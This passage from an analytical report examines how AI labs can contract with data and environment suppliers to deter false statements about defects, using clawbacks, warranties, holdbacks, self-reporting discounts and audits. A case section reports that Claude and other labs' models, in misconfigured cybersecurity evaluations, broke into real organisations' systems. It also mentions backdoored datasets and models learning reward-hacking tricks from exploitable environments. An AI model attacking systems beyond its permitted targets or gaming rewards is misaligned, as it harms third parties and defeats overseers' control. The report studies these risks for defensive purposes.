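*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models similar problems with one AI developer and a regulator. The regulator charges the developer for the harm its product actually causes. If both expect the same amount of harm and the developer can pay, this charge leads the developer to make the right decisions about testing and release. The charge is not enough if the developer expects less harm than the regulator does, because the developer then also expects to pay less. It is also not enough if it is capped at the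 developer's revenue, because the developer then ignores any harm above that amount.

The same two problems would affect the lab's clawback. If a risky supplier believes its chance of a defect is 10 per cent when it is really 30, the clawback would have to be $600 million to deter it at d = 0.02. If the supplier believes its risk is 5 per cent, no clawback would deter it, because it expects contract A's price to cover the clawback's expected cost. If the lab can recover no more than the roughly $1.0 million it paid, skipping the review saves the supplier $600,000 and adds only about $5,000 to its expected costs.

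Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by deciding how widely the developer may test the product, then approving or rejecting it based on the results. This still works when the developer is too optimistic or cannot pay. A lab could also accept a component only after a trial. But in their model a large enough trial always produces useful information, while a trial of a dataset may reveal nothing about a backdoor or a forged licence.

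### Refusing suppliers that admit a risk

If a cautious lab refuses every supplier that admits a serious risk, a risky supplier earns nothing by telling the truth, just as when contract B only covered its cost. Lying is then profitable whenever the clawback is below 2.4 / d. With a $2 million clawback and d = 0.02, a risky supplier that lies makes $0.59 million on average. If the lab uses that supplier's component without repair, it loses $0.99 million, whereas it would have gained $0.21 million by paying for the admission.

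Even occasional refusals can break the menu. Suppose the lab refuses a share r of the suppliers that choose contract B, before they have spent anything on the order. The risky supplier prefers B if

(1 − r)(P_B − 0.4) ≥ P_A − 0.30dW − 0.4

and the safe supplier prefers A if

P_A − 0.05dW − 1.0 ≥ (1 − r)(P_B − 1.0)

Adding the two conditions removes both prices and leaves

r ≤ 0.25dW / 0.6

With a $2 million clawback, the lab can refuse up to 42 per cent of admissions when d is 0.5, but only 1.7 per cent when d is 0.02. If the lab refuses more than that, no pair of prices separates the suppliers. Raising contract B's price to make up for the refusals would attract safe suppliers to B as well.

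The lab still has to be able to refuse some components. If a supplier admits that it found a backdoor, no sensible lab would train on the files. The lab could pay for the admission anyway and throw the component away. In the example, this would lose the lab $0.99 million at d = 0.02, about the same as using a risky component unknowingly. Paying could make sense for a defect that does much more than $5 million of harm, but like a reward for finding exploits, it could tempt a supplier to plant defects.

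### When suppliers can choose to skip the review

The calculations so far treat each supplier's risk as fixed, but a safe supplier may drop its review if that pays better. The review pays for itself only when the clawback reaches $2.4 million / d, the same amount that deters lying. At d = 0.02 and with a $2 million clawback, the review costs $600,000 and saves the supplier an average of only $10,000.

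Below that threshold, contract B's price affects whether suppliers admit to skipping the review, but it doesn't get them to do the review. If B pays $0.99 million, a supplier can skip the review, admit it and make $0.59 million, so paying well for admissions may expose the lab to more risk. If B pays only $0.4 million, suppliers can skip the review and lie about it.

The lab in the example could accept unreviewed work, because a repair costs $0.3 million and a review costs $0.6 million. If it knew that nobody reviewed their work, it would offer everyone $0.4 million, repair everything and gain $0.80 million per component. But that gain depends on the repair always working. An undetected defect does $5 million of harm, so if repair misses more than about 37 per cent of defects, the lab does better with a reviewed component at $1.0 million. If the lab pays $0.99 million under contract B, it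 starts to lose money once repair misses more than 14 per cent. BenchJack's results suggest that repairs could easily be that poor.

### When every supplier signs the same statement

If the lab does not pay enough for admissions and cannot impose a large enough clawback, risky suppliers sign the same clean statements as safe ones. This is pooling. Suppose the defect is one the lab can't repair, such as a missing licence for text that its model has already learned. If a share x of suppliers is risky, the most the lab can pay without losing money on average is

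1.5 − 0.25(1 − x) − 1.5x = 1.25(1 − x)

in millions of dollars, ignoring the small expected clawback. This is $1.0 million when x is 20 per cent. When more than a fifth of suppliers are risky, the lab can't cover a safe supplier's costs, and the safe suppliers leave. The remaining components are worth $1.5 million each but do an average of $1.5 million of harm, so a lab that understood this would stop buying altogether.

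Trade can continue if the lab can repair the defects. Once more than 4 per cent of suppliers are risky, repairing every component is cheaper than repairing none, and the lab gains $0.20 million per component regardless of the share of risky suppliers. When that share exceeds 25 per cent, the lab earns more by offering every supplier $0.4 million. Safe suppliers refuse that price and still leave the market, but the lab can use the risky suppliers' components.

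Real suppliers would probably leave the market gradually. Those that spend the most on review would go first, because a lower price hurts them most. Each departure raises the share of careless suppliers and lowers the price the lab can afford. A large vendor might stay but move its careful reviewers to customers in medicine or finance that pay more.

All this assumes that the lab knows how many suppliers are risky, but it may not. If a fifth of them are, an average component has a 10 per cent chance of a defect, twice what the clean statements suggest. After 500 components, the lab would have traced one defect on average, instead of 0.5, with a 37 per cent chance of having traced none. It could overpay for years without learning this from its own records.

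### How false reassurance misdirects the lab's checks

A clean statement can do harm if the lab checks less because of it. Suppose a check costs $40,000 and finds one defect in ten, which the lab can then fix for free. If a component has a 5 per cent chance of a defect, the check prevents an average of $25,000 of harm, so the lab skips it. But if a fifth of suppliers are hiding a 30 per cent risk, the average chance is 10 per cent, and the check would have prevented an average of $50,000 of harm. The lab would have made a better decision if it had ignored the statements and assumed the worst.

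The lab may also concentrate its checks on suppliers that told the truth. Suppose it buys 100 components. Suppliers admit a 30 per cent risk of a defect in each of ten components, and give clean statements for the other 90, of which 18 are false. On average, three of the ten admitted components are defective, and so are nine of the other 90. It makes sense to check the ten first, because each is three times as likely to be defective as an average component with a clean statement. But if the lab stops there, it misses three quarters of the defects.

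The lab's records then make honest suppliers look bad. If its checks find half of the defects in the ten components with admitted risks, it records 1.5 defects there on average. It traces only 2 per cent of the defects in the other 90, or about 0.2. A manager who compared the two totals might conclude that suppliers that admit risks do worse work, and stop buying from them. Other suppliers would learn to sign clean statements. The lab can reduce the problem by checking some components at random, whatever their suppliers say, and comparing suppliers only on those checks.

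### Small risks across many components

Labs train on many components at once, so small risks can add up. If a lab uses 40 components and each has a 5 per cent chance of an undisclosed defect, the chance that at least one is defective is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87 per cent

provided the defects are independent. If eight of the 40 really have a 30 per cent chance, this rises to about 99 per cent. So a lab that is comfortable with each purchase on its own may still be almost certain to train on something defective.

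Defects tend to occur together when suppliers share a source. Several vendors may have bought text from the same broker or hired the same firm to copy a website. Suppose the 40 components come from eight sources, five from each, and a flaw at a source affects all five. The chance of at least one defect falls to 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 per cent. But the average number of defective components is still two, because each flaw now affects five components. If all 40 came from one source, there would be a 5 per cent chance that every one was defective.

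Which case is worse depends on the kind of harm. One backdoor may be enough to compromise a model, so 40 independent risks are worse for a lab that fears backdoors. A few faulty graders among many sound ones may have little effect, but a large group that all reward the same trick could teach it to the model. Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable environments showed how badly a model can behave after training only on such material. A lab that worries about its model learning such tricks should pay more attention to shared sources.

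When suppliers share a source, their reports of no known problems are also less reassuring. Forty suppliers may each report this because they all relied on the same broker's word. The lists of sources and subcontractors in the disclosure schedule would help the lab notice such overlap and, once it has traced one defect, find the other affected components.

### Statements that only some suppliers can fake

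Clawbacks are weak when detection is rare, but a supplier may be unable to make certain false claims. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) distinguishes two ways to verify what people report. In probabilistic verification, a person can tell any lie but may be caught, as in the lab's example. In partial verification, some people are unable to tell certain lies. For instance, an environment maker that never ran tests may be unable to produce thousands of realistic test logs.

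Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) studies what a buyer can achieve when the claims a person can make depend on the truth. It examines the revelation principle, a basic result in contract theory. The principle holds that if anyone can make any claim, a buyer never needs a scheme that leads people to lie, because some scheme in which everyone tells the truth does just as well. Strausz's *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (2017) works through Green and Laffont's example of how the principle can fail when some claims are unavailable to some people.

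The example has three types of person and two outcomes, and it fits a purchase of environments. One maker has tested none of its tasks, another half and a third all of them. The lab wants to pay the first maker a low price and the other two a high price. The first maker can pretend to have tested half its tasks, because a short written summary is enough to support that claim, but it can't pretend to have tested them all, because the lab asks for logs as evidence. The second maker has enough logs to pretend that it tested all of its tasks.

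If the lab pays the high price to every maker that claims to have tested half or more, the maker with no tests writes a false summary and gets the high price. If the lab pays it only to makers that claim to have tested everything, the maker with no tests can't qualify, but the one that tested half exaggerates and gets it. Each maker is then paid the right price, but only because the lab has encouraged the one that tested half to lie.

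According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), the principle holds in its setting exactly when possible lies meet this condition: if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. The maker with no tests violates this condition. The paper also proves that when the condition fails, finding the best scheme is NP-hard, even with only two possible outcomes, so no known method stays fast as the number of types grows. A lab with hundreds of possible combinations of claims and evidence can't expect to calculate an ideal contract.

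Strausz shows that the lab can avoid encouraging the lie by separating what a maker says from the evidence it must show. The lab asks each maker how much it tested, and requires logs from any maker that claims to have tested half or more. The maker that tested half can then tell the truth and still get the high price. A disclosure schedule should therefore specify the evidence required for each possible answer, especially for answers that earn the maker more money.

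A buyer can get the same results without specifying the evidence if it can impose a punishment that every type of person would want to avoid. Strausz notes that such a punishment is usually available where money changes hands, because the buyer can impose a large fine. A supplier with no assets would not fear a fine much, so evidence matters more with small firms.

Evidence works better for good news than for bad. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) consider AI agents that can withhold evidence of their abilities but cannot fake it. In one application, the designer of a contract does not know how capable or how biased an agent is. The designer can do as well as if it knew both when more capable agents are less biased, but gains nothing by asking the agent when more capable agents are more biased.

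A similar pattern seems likely among suppliers, though that work isn't about them. A maker that tested its environments carefully wants to show its logs because they help it get a better price. A maker that found an exploit may want to hide the log that describes it, and without that log it looks the same as a maker that found nothing. A lab that asks for evidence can therefore learn that testing took place, but it is less likely to learn about bad results unless the supplier has to hand over a complete record from which it can't remove anything.

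### Reputation and repeat business

A reasonable objection to these calculations is that a supplier caught lying stands to lose more than the clawback. The lab may stop buying from it, and other labs may hear about the lie. If F is the future profit the supplier would lose, it will review its work when

0.25d(W + F) ≥ 0.6

With a $2 million clawback, F must be at least $2.8 million when d is 0.5, but $118 million when d is 0.02. If half of the earlier firm's $12 million annual revenue is profit, the threat of losing less than six months' profit is enough to keep it honest at d = 0.5. At d = 0.02, it would have to fear losing almost 20 years of profit from all its customers. Founders who hope to sell their start-up in two years will not look that far ahead.

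Reputation could work better with a large vendor. Suppose a vendor fills 100 orders like the one in the example. Skipping every review would save it $60 million but raise the chance that the lab traces at least one defect to it from about 10 per cent to 45 per cent. After allowing for clawbacks, reviewing is more profitable if being caught would cost the vendor more than about $165 million in future profit. The prospect of losing most of its customers might well deter a firm of Mercor's size, but the prospect of losing one probably would not.

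Future business is also worth protecting only if honest work is profitable. Contract A leaves a safe supplier with no profit, so the supplier would lose nothing if the lab stopped ordering. If the supplier expects 20 more orders, the lab would have to leave it a profit of about $140,000 on each when d is 0.5. When d is 0.02, the required profit rises to $5.9 million per order, which is more than the $1.5 million the component is worth.

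There is little public evidence on how AI labs react when a vendor fails them. Mercor's March 2026 breach became widely known, yet the company had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A breach is different from a false statement, and Mercor may have lost some customers despite the higher total. Still, the case suggests that a vendor can keep growing through a serious public failure when demand is strong.

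A lab that drops every supplier with a traced defect will also punish some careful ones. If a fifth of suppliers are risky, 60 per cent of traced defects come from them and 40 per cent come from safe suppliers that did the review but were unlucky. The lab could check a supplier's review records before deciding, so that it drops only those that lied.

Reputation would be a stronger deterrent if labs told each other what they found. Suppose five labs buy the same component and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of tracing a defect in it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent, which cuts the total penalty needed from $120 million to about $25 million. Labs may be reluctant to share findings because they are competitors and their contracts often require secrecy. They would also have to be careful with accusations, since a false one could ruin a vendor with three customers.

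## Terms that keep a false statement costly after delivery

Once a lab has paid in full, its supplier has little reason to correct a false statement. The contract can give it one by raising the chance of tracing a defect, d, or the amount the lab can actually collect, W. Nobody outside the labs can say how many of the terms below labs already use. The evidence for these terms comes mainly from food, manufacturing and environmental law.

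### Warranties and what the supplier knows

A warranty is a promise that a statement is true. If the statement is false, the buyer can claim without proving that the seller lied or was careless. Without a warranty, a lab that traced a defect might still have to show what the supplier's staff knew, and would often collect nothing. SCL's *AI Clauses Project* (2023), a set of template contract terms from a British technology-law association, includes a clause under which the supplier "shall ensure" that it has the permissions and licences to use its training data.

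Suppliers often ask to add the words "so far as the supplier is aware" to a warranty. A careful vendor has a fair reason to want them, since it can't rule out a well-forged consent form. But they also protect a vendor that never checked. In the running example, the risky supplier skips its review and so knows of no defects. With those words in the warranty, it could sign contract A and never owe the clawback. To attract it to contract B, the lab would have to pay $1.0 million, instead of the $0.75 million needed without those words when the lab traces half of all defects.

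A better compromise is to require the vendor to make specified inquiries. The vendor promises that it asked every subcontractor for its licences, checked 300 records against them and knows of no unlicensed record. It isn't liable for a forgery that these steps would have missed, but it breaks the contract if it skipped them, even if every record turns out to be licensed. Britain's Insurance Act 2015 similarly requires a business buying insurance to disclose what it knows and what a reasonable search would have revealed.

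The contract should also name the people whose knowledge counts as the vendor's. If it names only the directors, the vendor can truthfully deny knowing about a risk that its project managers knew about.

### Clawbacks, caps and the legal limit on agreed damages

The clawback fixes W in advance, so the lab doesn't have to prove its loss in court. A supplier's lawyers will usually ask to cap total liability, often at the fees paid, and the cap replaces W whenever it is lower. A lab could accept a cap for defects that the stated inquiries missed, but remove it for statements the supplier knew were false and for stated inquiries the supplier never made. English courts, and many American ones, won't let a party limit liability for its own fraud anyway.

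The law also limits how large W can be. American courts enforce agreed damages only if the amount is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. They treat anything much larger as a penalty, and the buyer then has to prove its real loss. English courts have been somewhat more generous since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015. They enforce the agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest in having the contract performed.

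Deterrence may require a larger clawback than a court would enforce. In the example, it requires $2.4 million divided by d, the share of defects the lab traces. A defect does $5 million of harm, so a court might accept a clawback of about that size, but this is enough to deter only if the lab traces at least 48 per cent of defects. If it traces only 2 per cent, the necessary clawback is $120 million, or 24 times the loss, and a court would almost certainly refuse to enforce it.

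A lab might argue that its potential losses are larger, because a backdoor could force it to retrain a whole model. But it would need to have estimated that cost when it signed the contract, and a small supplier still couldn't pay it. American courts can award punitive damages for fraud, but generally not for an ordinary breach of contract. To prove fraud, the lab would have to show that the supplier knew its statement was false, and the warranty was meant to avoid the need for that proof.

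### Holding back part of the price

A holdback protects the lab when a firm has no money to collect, because the lab already has the cash, but it does not make defects easier to trace.

Suppose the supplier in the example has no assets, so the lab can't collect any clawback. The lab instead holds back $500,000 of contract A's price for a year and traces half of all defects in that time. The safe supplier expects to lose 0.05 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $12,500, and at an interest rate of 10 per cent it pays another $50,000 to borrow while it waits. The lab must therefore pay $1,062,500 under contract A. If the risky supplier signed A, it would expect to lose $75,000 and pay the same $50,000 in interest, which would leave it $937,500, so the lab must pay at least that much under contract B.

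Without a holdback, the lab would have to pay $1.0 million under either contract, so the holdback saves it $62,500 on each risky supplier. On each safe one, the lab pays $50,000 more for the delay but gets back $20,000 if it earns 4 per cent on the money it holds. The holdback is therefore worthwhile only if at least about a third of suppliers are risky. It also can't eliminate the risky supplier's rent, because even a lab that traced every defect would need to hold back $2.4 million to do that, more than twice the price.

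The holdback works much better if it depends on whether the supplier did the review instead of whether a defect is found. A supplier that skips the review delivers a defect only 30 per cent of the time, but its statement that it did the review is always false. Suppose the lab checks the review logs within a month of delivery and catches four out of five suppliers that skipped the review. If it holds back $750,000 until then, a risky supplier that signs contract A expects to lose 0.8 × $750,000 = $600,000, which is everything it saved. Waiting a month costs about $6,000. Contract A can then pay just over $1.0 million and contract B only $0.4 million, even if the lab almost never traces a defect.

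The four-in-five figure is invented, and it would be lower if suppliers forged convincing logs. The lab will also wrongly reject some genuine logs. If it rejects 2 per cent of them, a safe supplier loses an average of $15,000 per order and will want a higher price. An honest supplier may also worry that the lab will falsely claim a fault to keep the money. Placing the money with an escrow agent, an independent party that releases it under agreed rules, reduces this worry.

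### Deferred payment or inspection

Babich and Tang studied this choice in a 2012 paper on suppliers that secretly adulterate their products. Several scandals involving melamine, an industrial chemical, had made the problem urgent. Standard protein tests measure nitrogen instead of protein, and melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, so suppliers could add it to poor wheat gluten or watered-down milk and still pass. The adulterated gluten led to the 2007 pet food recall, and in 2008 contaminated milk powder made about 300,000 Chinese children ill and killed six.

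Babich and Tang compare a buyer that inspects goods and pays at once with one that pays later, and only if customers have found no adulteration by then. They find that deferred payment can stop adulteration completely, while inspection cannot. If inspection kept every supplier honest, the buyer would save money by no longer inspecting, and cheating would be profitable again.

In an invented example, a sound item costs $8 to make, an adulterated one costs $5, and the buyer defers its $10 payment, withholding it if the adulteration is discovered first. An honest supplier makes $2. A cheat makes $5 if nobody finds out before payment and loses $5 otherwise, so cheating is no longer more profitable than honesty once the chance of discovery reaches 30 per cent. The buyer has to defer payment for four months if customers discover 10 per cent of the remaining cases each month, and for three years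 if they discover only 1 per cent.

Delaying payment is expensive when the supplier borrows at a higher rate than the buyer. With a gap of 7 percentage points, a four-month delay costs about 23 cents an item and a three-year delay about $2.10, which is more than the honest supplier's whole profit. Babich and Tang find that the choice between deferred payment and inspection depends on the size of this gap relative to the speed of discovery. It also depends on the cost and accuracy of inspection, the buyer's liability for harm and how much the supplier saves by adulterating the product. Using both methods together adds nothing in their model.

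That last result may not carry over to AI, because inspection and time reveal different defects. A lab can find a broken grader by inspecting it, but may learn that a licence is missing only when an author sues. Deferred payment probably works less well for backdoors than it did for milk, because melamine made people ill, whereas a backdoor's trigger could go unused for years while the lab waits.

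Deferred payment is most useful when the truth is certain to be discovered. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, study a seller who can observe for free, after the sale, what the item was worth to the buyer. The buyer states a value and leaves that amount as a deposit. The seller may return part of the deposit as a reward if the statement proves true; otherwise the buyer loses the deposit but pays no further penalty.

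Suppose one buyer values a licence at $40,000 and another at $80,000, and a buyer that states $40,000 pays a deposit of that amount for a 70 per cent chance of getting the licence. That chance is worth $28,000 to the first buyer, so the seller returns $12,000 of the deposit when a later inspection shows the statement was true. The chance is worth $56,000 to the second buyer, but if it understates its value it loses the whole deposit and gains only $16,000. Without the inspection, it would pay $28,000 and gain $28,000. The inspection therefore reduces the information rent the seller has to leave the second buyer by $12,000.

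In an example from earlier work by Alaei and colleagues, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and this method earns the seller about 0.38 on average, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price. But the seller needs some idea of what buyers are like. Bayrak and Bichler find that the advantage disappears if the seller knows only the lowest and highest possible values and prepares for the worst case.

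Like the seller, a lab has to rely on statements from a better-informed party. It could use deposits for facts it will certainly learn, such as how many tasks in an environment need repair during the first three months. The method suits small firms because it needs no penalty beyond the deposit. It doesn't suit claims about consent or backdoors, because the model behind it assumes an inspection that is free and always right.

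### Bonds and insurance

A surety bond is a promise by a third party (the surety, usually an insurer) to pay the lab if the supplier can't. The surety then tries to recover the money from the supplier. A bond lets the lab collect more than the supplier owns, but it doesn't give a poor supplier any more to lose. It makes suppliers more honest mainly because the surety examines the firm before issuing the bond and may demand collateral or refuse a careless applicant.

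Liability insurance can weaken the supplier's incentive to avoid false statements. If a policy covers all but the first $200,000 of a $2 million clawback, the lab collects in full but the supplier loses only $200,000. At d = 0.5, skipping the review then adds $25,000 to the supplier's expected losses instead of $250,000, unless the insurer notices and charges more. Policies usually exclude deliberate dishonesty, so a supplier proven to have lied still bears the penalty, but the insurer won't pay the lab. A lab should therefore treat insurance as compensation for honest mistakes and rely on other terms to discourage lies.

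### Time limits, records and subcontractors

The discovery period sets how long after delivery the lab can make a claim. If the lab will eventually trace half of all defects but only 30 per cent in the first year, a one-year period reduces d from 0.5 to 0.3. The clawback needed for deterrence then rises from $4.8 million to $8 million, which is probably more than a court would enforce.

Retained samples and logs make it easier to show where a defect came from. If sealed copies of each delivery let a lab show the source of 90 per cent, instead of half, of the defects it finds, d in the earlier example rises from 0.2 to 0.36 and the necessary clawback falls from $12 million to about $6.7 million. In *The AI Contract Conundrum*, the law firm Bird & Bird similarly advises keeping an audit trail of an AI system's testing in case problems appear later.

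A supplier has little reason to preserve records that could be used against it. The contract could require the supplier to keep them for the whole discovery period, and treat a statement as false if the records behind it have disappeared. The lab should keep its own copies where it can. The lab and supplier should agree in advance on who may see the records, since they may contain other customers' secrets.

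A vendor that relies on subcontractors needs the same terms from them. It should collect their signed statements and require them to keep records, and it should remain liable to the lab for defects in what they supply. The lab can then trace a defect past the vendor to a text broker or a website developer, and the vendor can recover some of its loss from the firm responsible. A vendor whose broker promises nothing has to bear the whole loss, which gives it a good reason to choose another broker.

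### One supplier's error at four labs

In 2026 a mistake by one supplier, Irregular, affected Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular is a Tel Aviv company that tests unreleased models' hacking abilities, not a data vendor. The mistake was the misconfiguration that left the internet open in Anthropic's tests. Nobody has shown that Irregular knowingly made a false statement, but the case is still useful because several customers relied on the same false belief about a supplier's product.

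The models had to find hidden information in simulated networks. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. On 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an unrelated break-in by its own models, Anthropic began searching 141,006 old test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It informed Irregular on 27 July. Anthropic writes that neither company knew of the misconfiguration before the search.

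A person who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six. Even Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, in which the company found a fourth incident in August. That incident dated from January, so a six-month discovery period would already have expired.

The other labs seem to have learned of their cases from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. Meta also said it had learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then said it had told all the developers concerned in late July.

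Irregular appears to have warned its customers quickly, but the public learned much more slowly. On 7 August the company declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

The accounts also differ on what went wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published later in August, traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". Its staff had chosen a fictional company name that matched a real web domain, and some models attacked the real site. But Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and only one involved a matching name. All three did depend on the open internet connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that incidents with a shared cause are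 still separate incidents. He also noted that the post gave no dates and made no claims an outsider could disprove.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said the isolation controls had not been configured and that the company fixed them the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The episode has not obviously hurt the company. It was worth about $450 million in September 2025, and a year later Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported it was seeking money at more than three times that value.

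### A right to ask later

After these incidents, a commentary in SC Media proposed new terms for contracts with AI testers. Incident clauses usually require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own project. The proposed terms would also require notice when a tester finds a serious fault in any system that the customer's tests used, even if the tester found it during someone else's test. The customer could then ask whether its own past runs were affected, and the tester would have to check and answer.

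To be able to answer, the tester would keep a dated record of each run, listing the environment's version and actual network settings, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. SC Media points out that without such records, finding out who was affected means reconstructing old runs by hand. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) asks companies whether their logs would still exist when needed.

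Sharing the evidence can also cause delays. Lawyers for all sides had to work out whether Irregular could legally share its logs with the labs, according to a Hebrew report in Globes. Irregular now recommends agreeing in advance on rules for sharing transcripts.

A lab could adapt the right for data and environments. If a vendor learned that one broker's text was stolen, it would have to tell every customer whose component contained text from that broker. After finding a defect elsewhere, the lab could also ask the vendor to search its records. The vendor would need to record which sources and software versions went into each delivery, but it wouldn't have to name its other customers. This right raises d, because one customer's discovery can expose the same defect at all the others. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys also advises customers to consider suppliers' continuing responsibility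 for removing erroneous data, and such a notice would be the natural first step in removing it.

### Reduced liability for suppliers that report first

If a supplier that reports a defect after delivery faces the full clawback, silence is cheaper whenever there is a chance that nobody will find out. Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that law enforcers can solve this problem by letting offenders who report themselves pay slightly less than the average penalty they would expect if they said nothing. Offenders then prefer to report, but breaking the rules becomes hardly more attractive because they still expect to pay almost as much as before. Enforcers also save the cost of investigating those who come forward.

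With a $2 million clawback and d = 0.5, a supplier that stays silent about a known defect expects to pay $1.0 million, so the lab could charge a supplier that reports one $950,000. At d = 0.02 the expected payment is only $40,000, and the charge would have to be less than that. Such a low charge can make sense even for a defect that would do $5 million of harm, because if the report arrives before training, the lab can repair the component for $0.3 million and avoid the harm. Innes made a similar point about pollution in 1999, noting that one benefit of self-reporting is that the clean-up can start sooner.

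A reporting rule weakens deterrence if the lab charges too little for a report. Suppose the lab traces half of all defects but charges only $100,000 for a report, and suppliers always discover their defects after delivery. A risky supplier can sign contract A, skip the review and report any defect that appears, at an average cost of $30,000 instead of $300,000. The lab would then have to pay $975,000 under contract B to attract that supplier, up from $750,000. If the charge is just below dW, contract B's price hardly changes. So when tracing is rare, a reporting rule can help the lab learn about defects, but it can't make up for weak deterrence.

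The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has such a scheme. Under its audit policy, it can waive the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. The company must also report the violation before the agency or somebody else would have found it. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rules.

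Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that reported violations under the policy and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Their earlier study found that facilities were more likely to report if the agency had recently inspected them or taken action against them, so voluntary reporting seems to depend partly on a credible threat of discovery. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies reported tended to be minor, such as paperwork failures. A lab's vendors might likewise report mislabelled files far more often than stolen text.

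The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the American government, offers a smaller discount. Courts normally order three times the government's loss, but may order as little as twice the loss if the contractor reports within 30 days of learning the facts and cooperates fully. The contractor must report before any legal action over the violation has begun and before it knows of any investigation.

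A lab could combine these ideas in the following rule, which is a proposal:

- The supplier reports within 21 days of learning of the defect, and before the lab has asked about it.
- It pays a charge set separately for each kind of defect, slightly below the lab's estimate of dW.
- It hands over the relevant records and identifies every other delivery that may have the same defect.
- It gets no reduction if it reports the same fault again after promising to fix it.

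The rule also has to cover cases where another customer finds the defect first. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem only after Anthropic had found it, but the warning was still useful. A lab that wants such warnings should keep the discount available until it raises the problem itself.

It is harder to decide whether to give the discount to a supplier that never made the inquiries it claimed to have made when it signed. Refusing the discount discourages such false statements, but it also gives that supplier a reason to stay silent about a defect it finds later. A lab might reasonably refuse the discount for an ordinary bug, but it would probably rather give it for a possible backdoor so that the supplier reports it.

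### Laws that require suppliers to inform developers

No law found for this report gives AI labs a general right to learn what their data vendors know. The closest is Article 25 of the EU AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk AI system and any firm that supplies tools, services, components or processes for that system must sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Firms that make such tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

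The article may well cover data vendors and fine-tuning contractors. It does not mention datasets by name, but the Act's preamble refers to suppliers that help with training, retraining and testing models. The bigger limit is that the article applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It does not cover a vendor that supplies a lab's general-purpose model unless the lab also offers a high-risk system that uses the vendor's work. The EU has also postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, the parties must work out for themselves which facts the supplier has to provide.

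The Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the type and origin of their training data, among other things, which gives a lab a good reason to ask its vendors. But the Act doesn't oblige those vendors to answer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulation should reach further along the supply chain. They say companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, so firms further down the chain may not know about the risks.

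European privacy law is stricter, but covers only personal data. A vendor that handles such data on a lab's behalf must tell the lab about a breach without undue delay and provide the information needed to show that it follows the rules. A vendor that sells personal data from its own collection must instead tell everyone who received the data when it corrects or erases somebody's data at that person's request, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A lab could therefore learn that one person's record should not be in its dataset without learning that the vendor never had consent for the rest.

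In the United States and England, a seller in an ordinary commercial deal may be liable for a false statement or a misleading half-truth, but usually not for silence. A lab that wants to hear about a defect after delivery therefore has to write a duty to disclose into the contract.

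## Audits and certificates, and how suppliers respond to them

An audit examines a supplier's premises, records and staff. It can check claims that can't be verified from the component itself, such as a promise that somebody reviewed every task. But suppliers can prepare for audits, and in some conditions more auditing leads to less careful work. Most of the research concerns factories, so applying it to AI suppliers involves some guesswork.

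### What an audit can show

Factory auditors review documents, tour the plant and interview employees, according to Newswise. At a data vendor the documents matter most, because many of the workers are contractors who work from home. If a vendor says that experts spent 15 minutes reviewing each of 20,000 items, its payroll should show 5,000 hours of review. If it shows only 1,200, the statement is false. Auditors can also find an unlisted subcontractor in bank payments, or an undeclared customer in invoices. Tests of the dataset would probably not reveal any of these problems.

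Newswise also describes how factories deceive auditors by using software to produce two sets of records, hiding waste-water pipes and coaching employees before interviews. A data vendor could similarly have a language model write a review log the night before the audit. An auditor can make this harder by comparing the log with records the vendor doesn't control, such as bank statements and cloud-computing bills.

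### Choosing whom to audit

A hypothetical lab has 100 suppliers, 20 of them careless, and enough money for 20 audits a year. Each audit of a careless supplier has an 80 per cent chance of exposing it. If the lab chooses at random, it exposes about three careless suppliers a year. If 25 suppliers look risky, perhaps because they are new or unusually cheap, and ten of those are careless, the lab can expose about six by auditing only within that group.

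Ten of the other 75 suppliers are careless too, and all 75 would soon notice that nobody audits them. If the lab moves five of its audits to randomly chosen suppliers in this larger group, it still exposes about five careless suppliers in total. It also learns whether its signs of risk predict carelessness.

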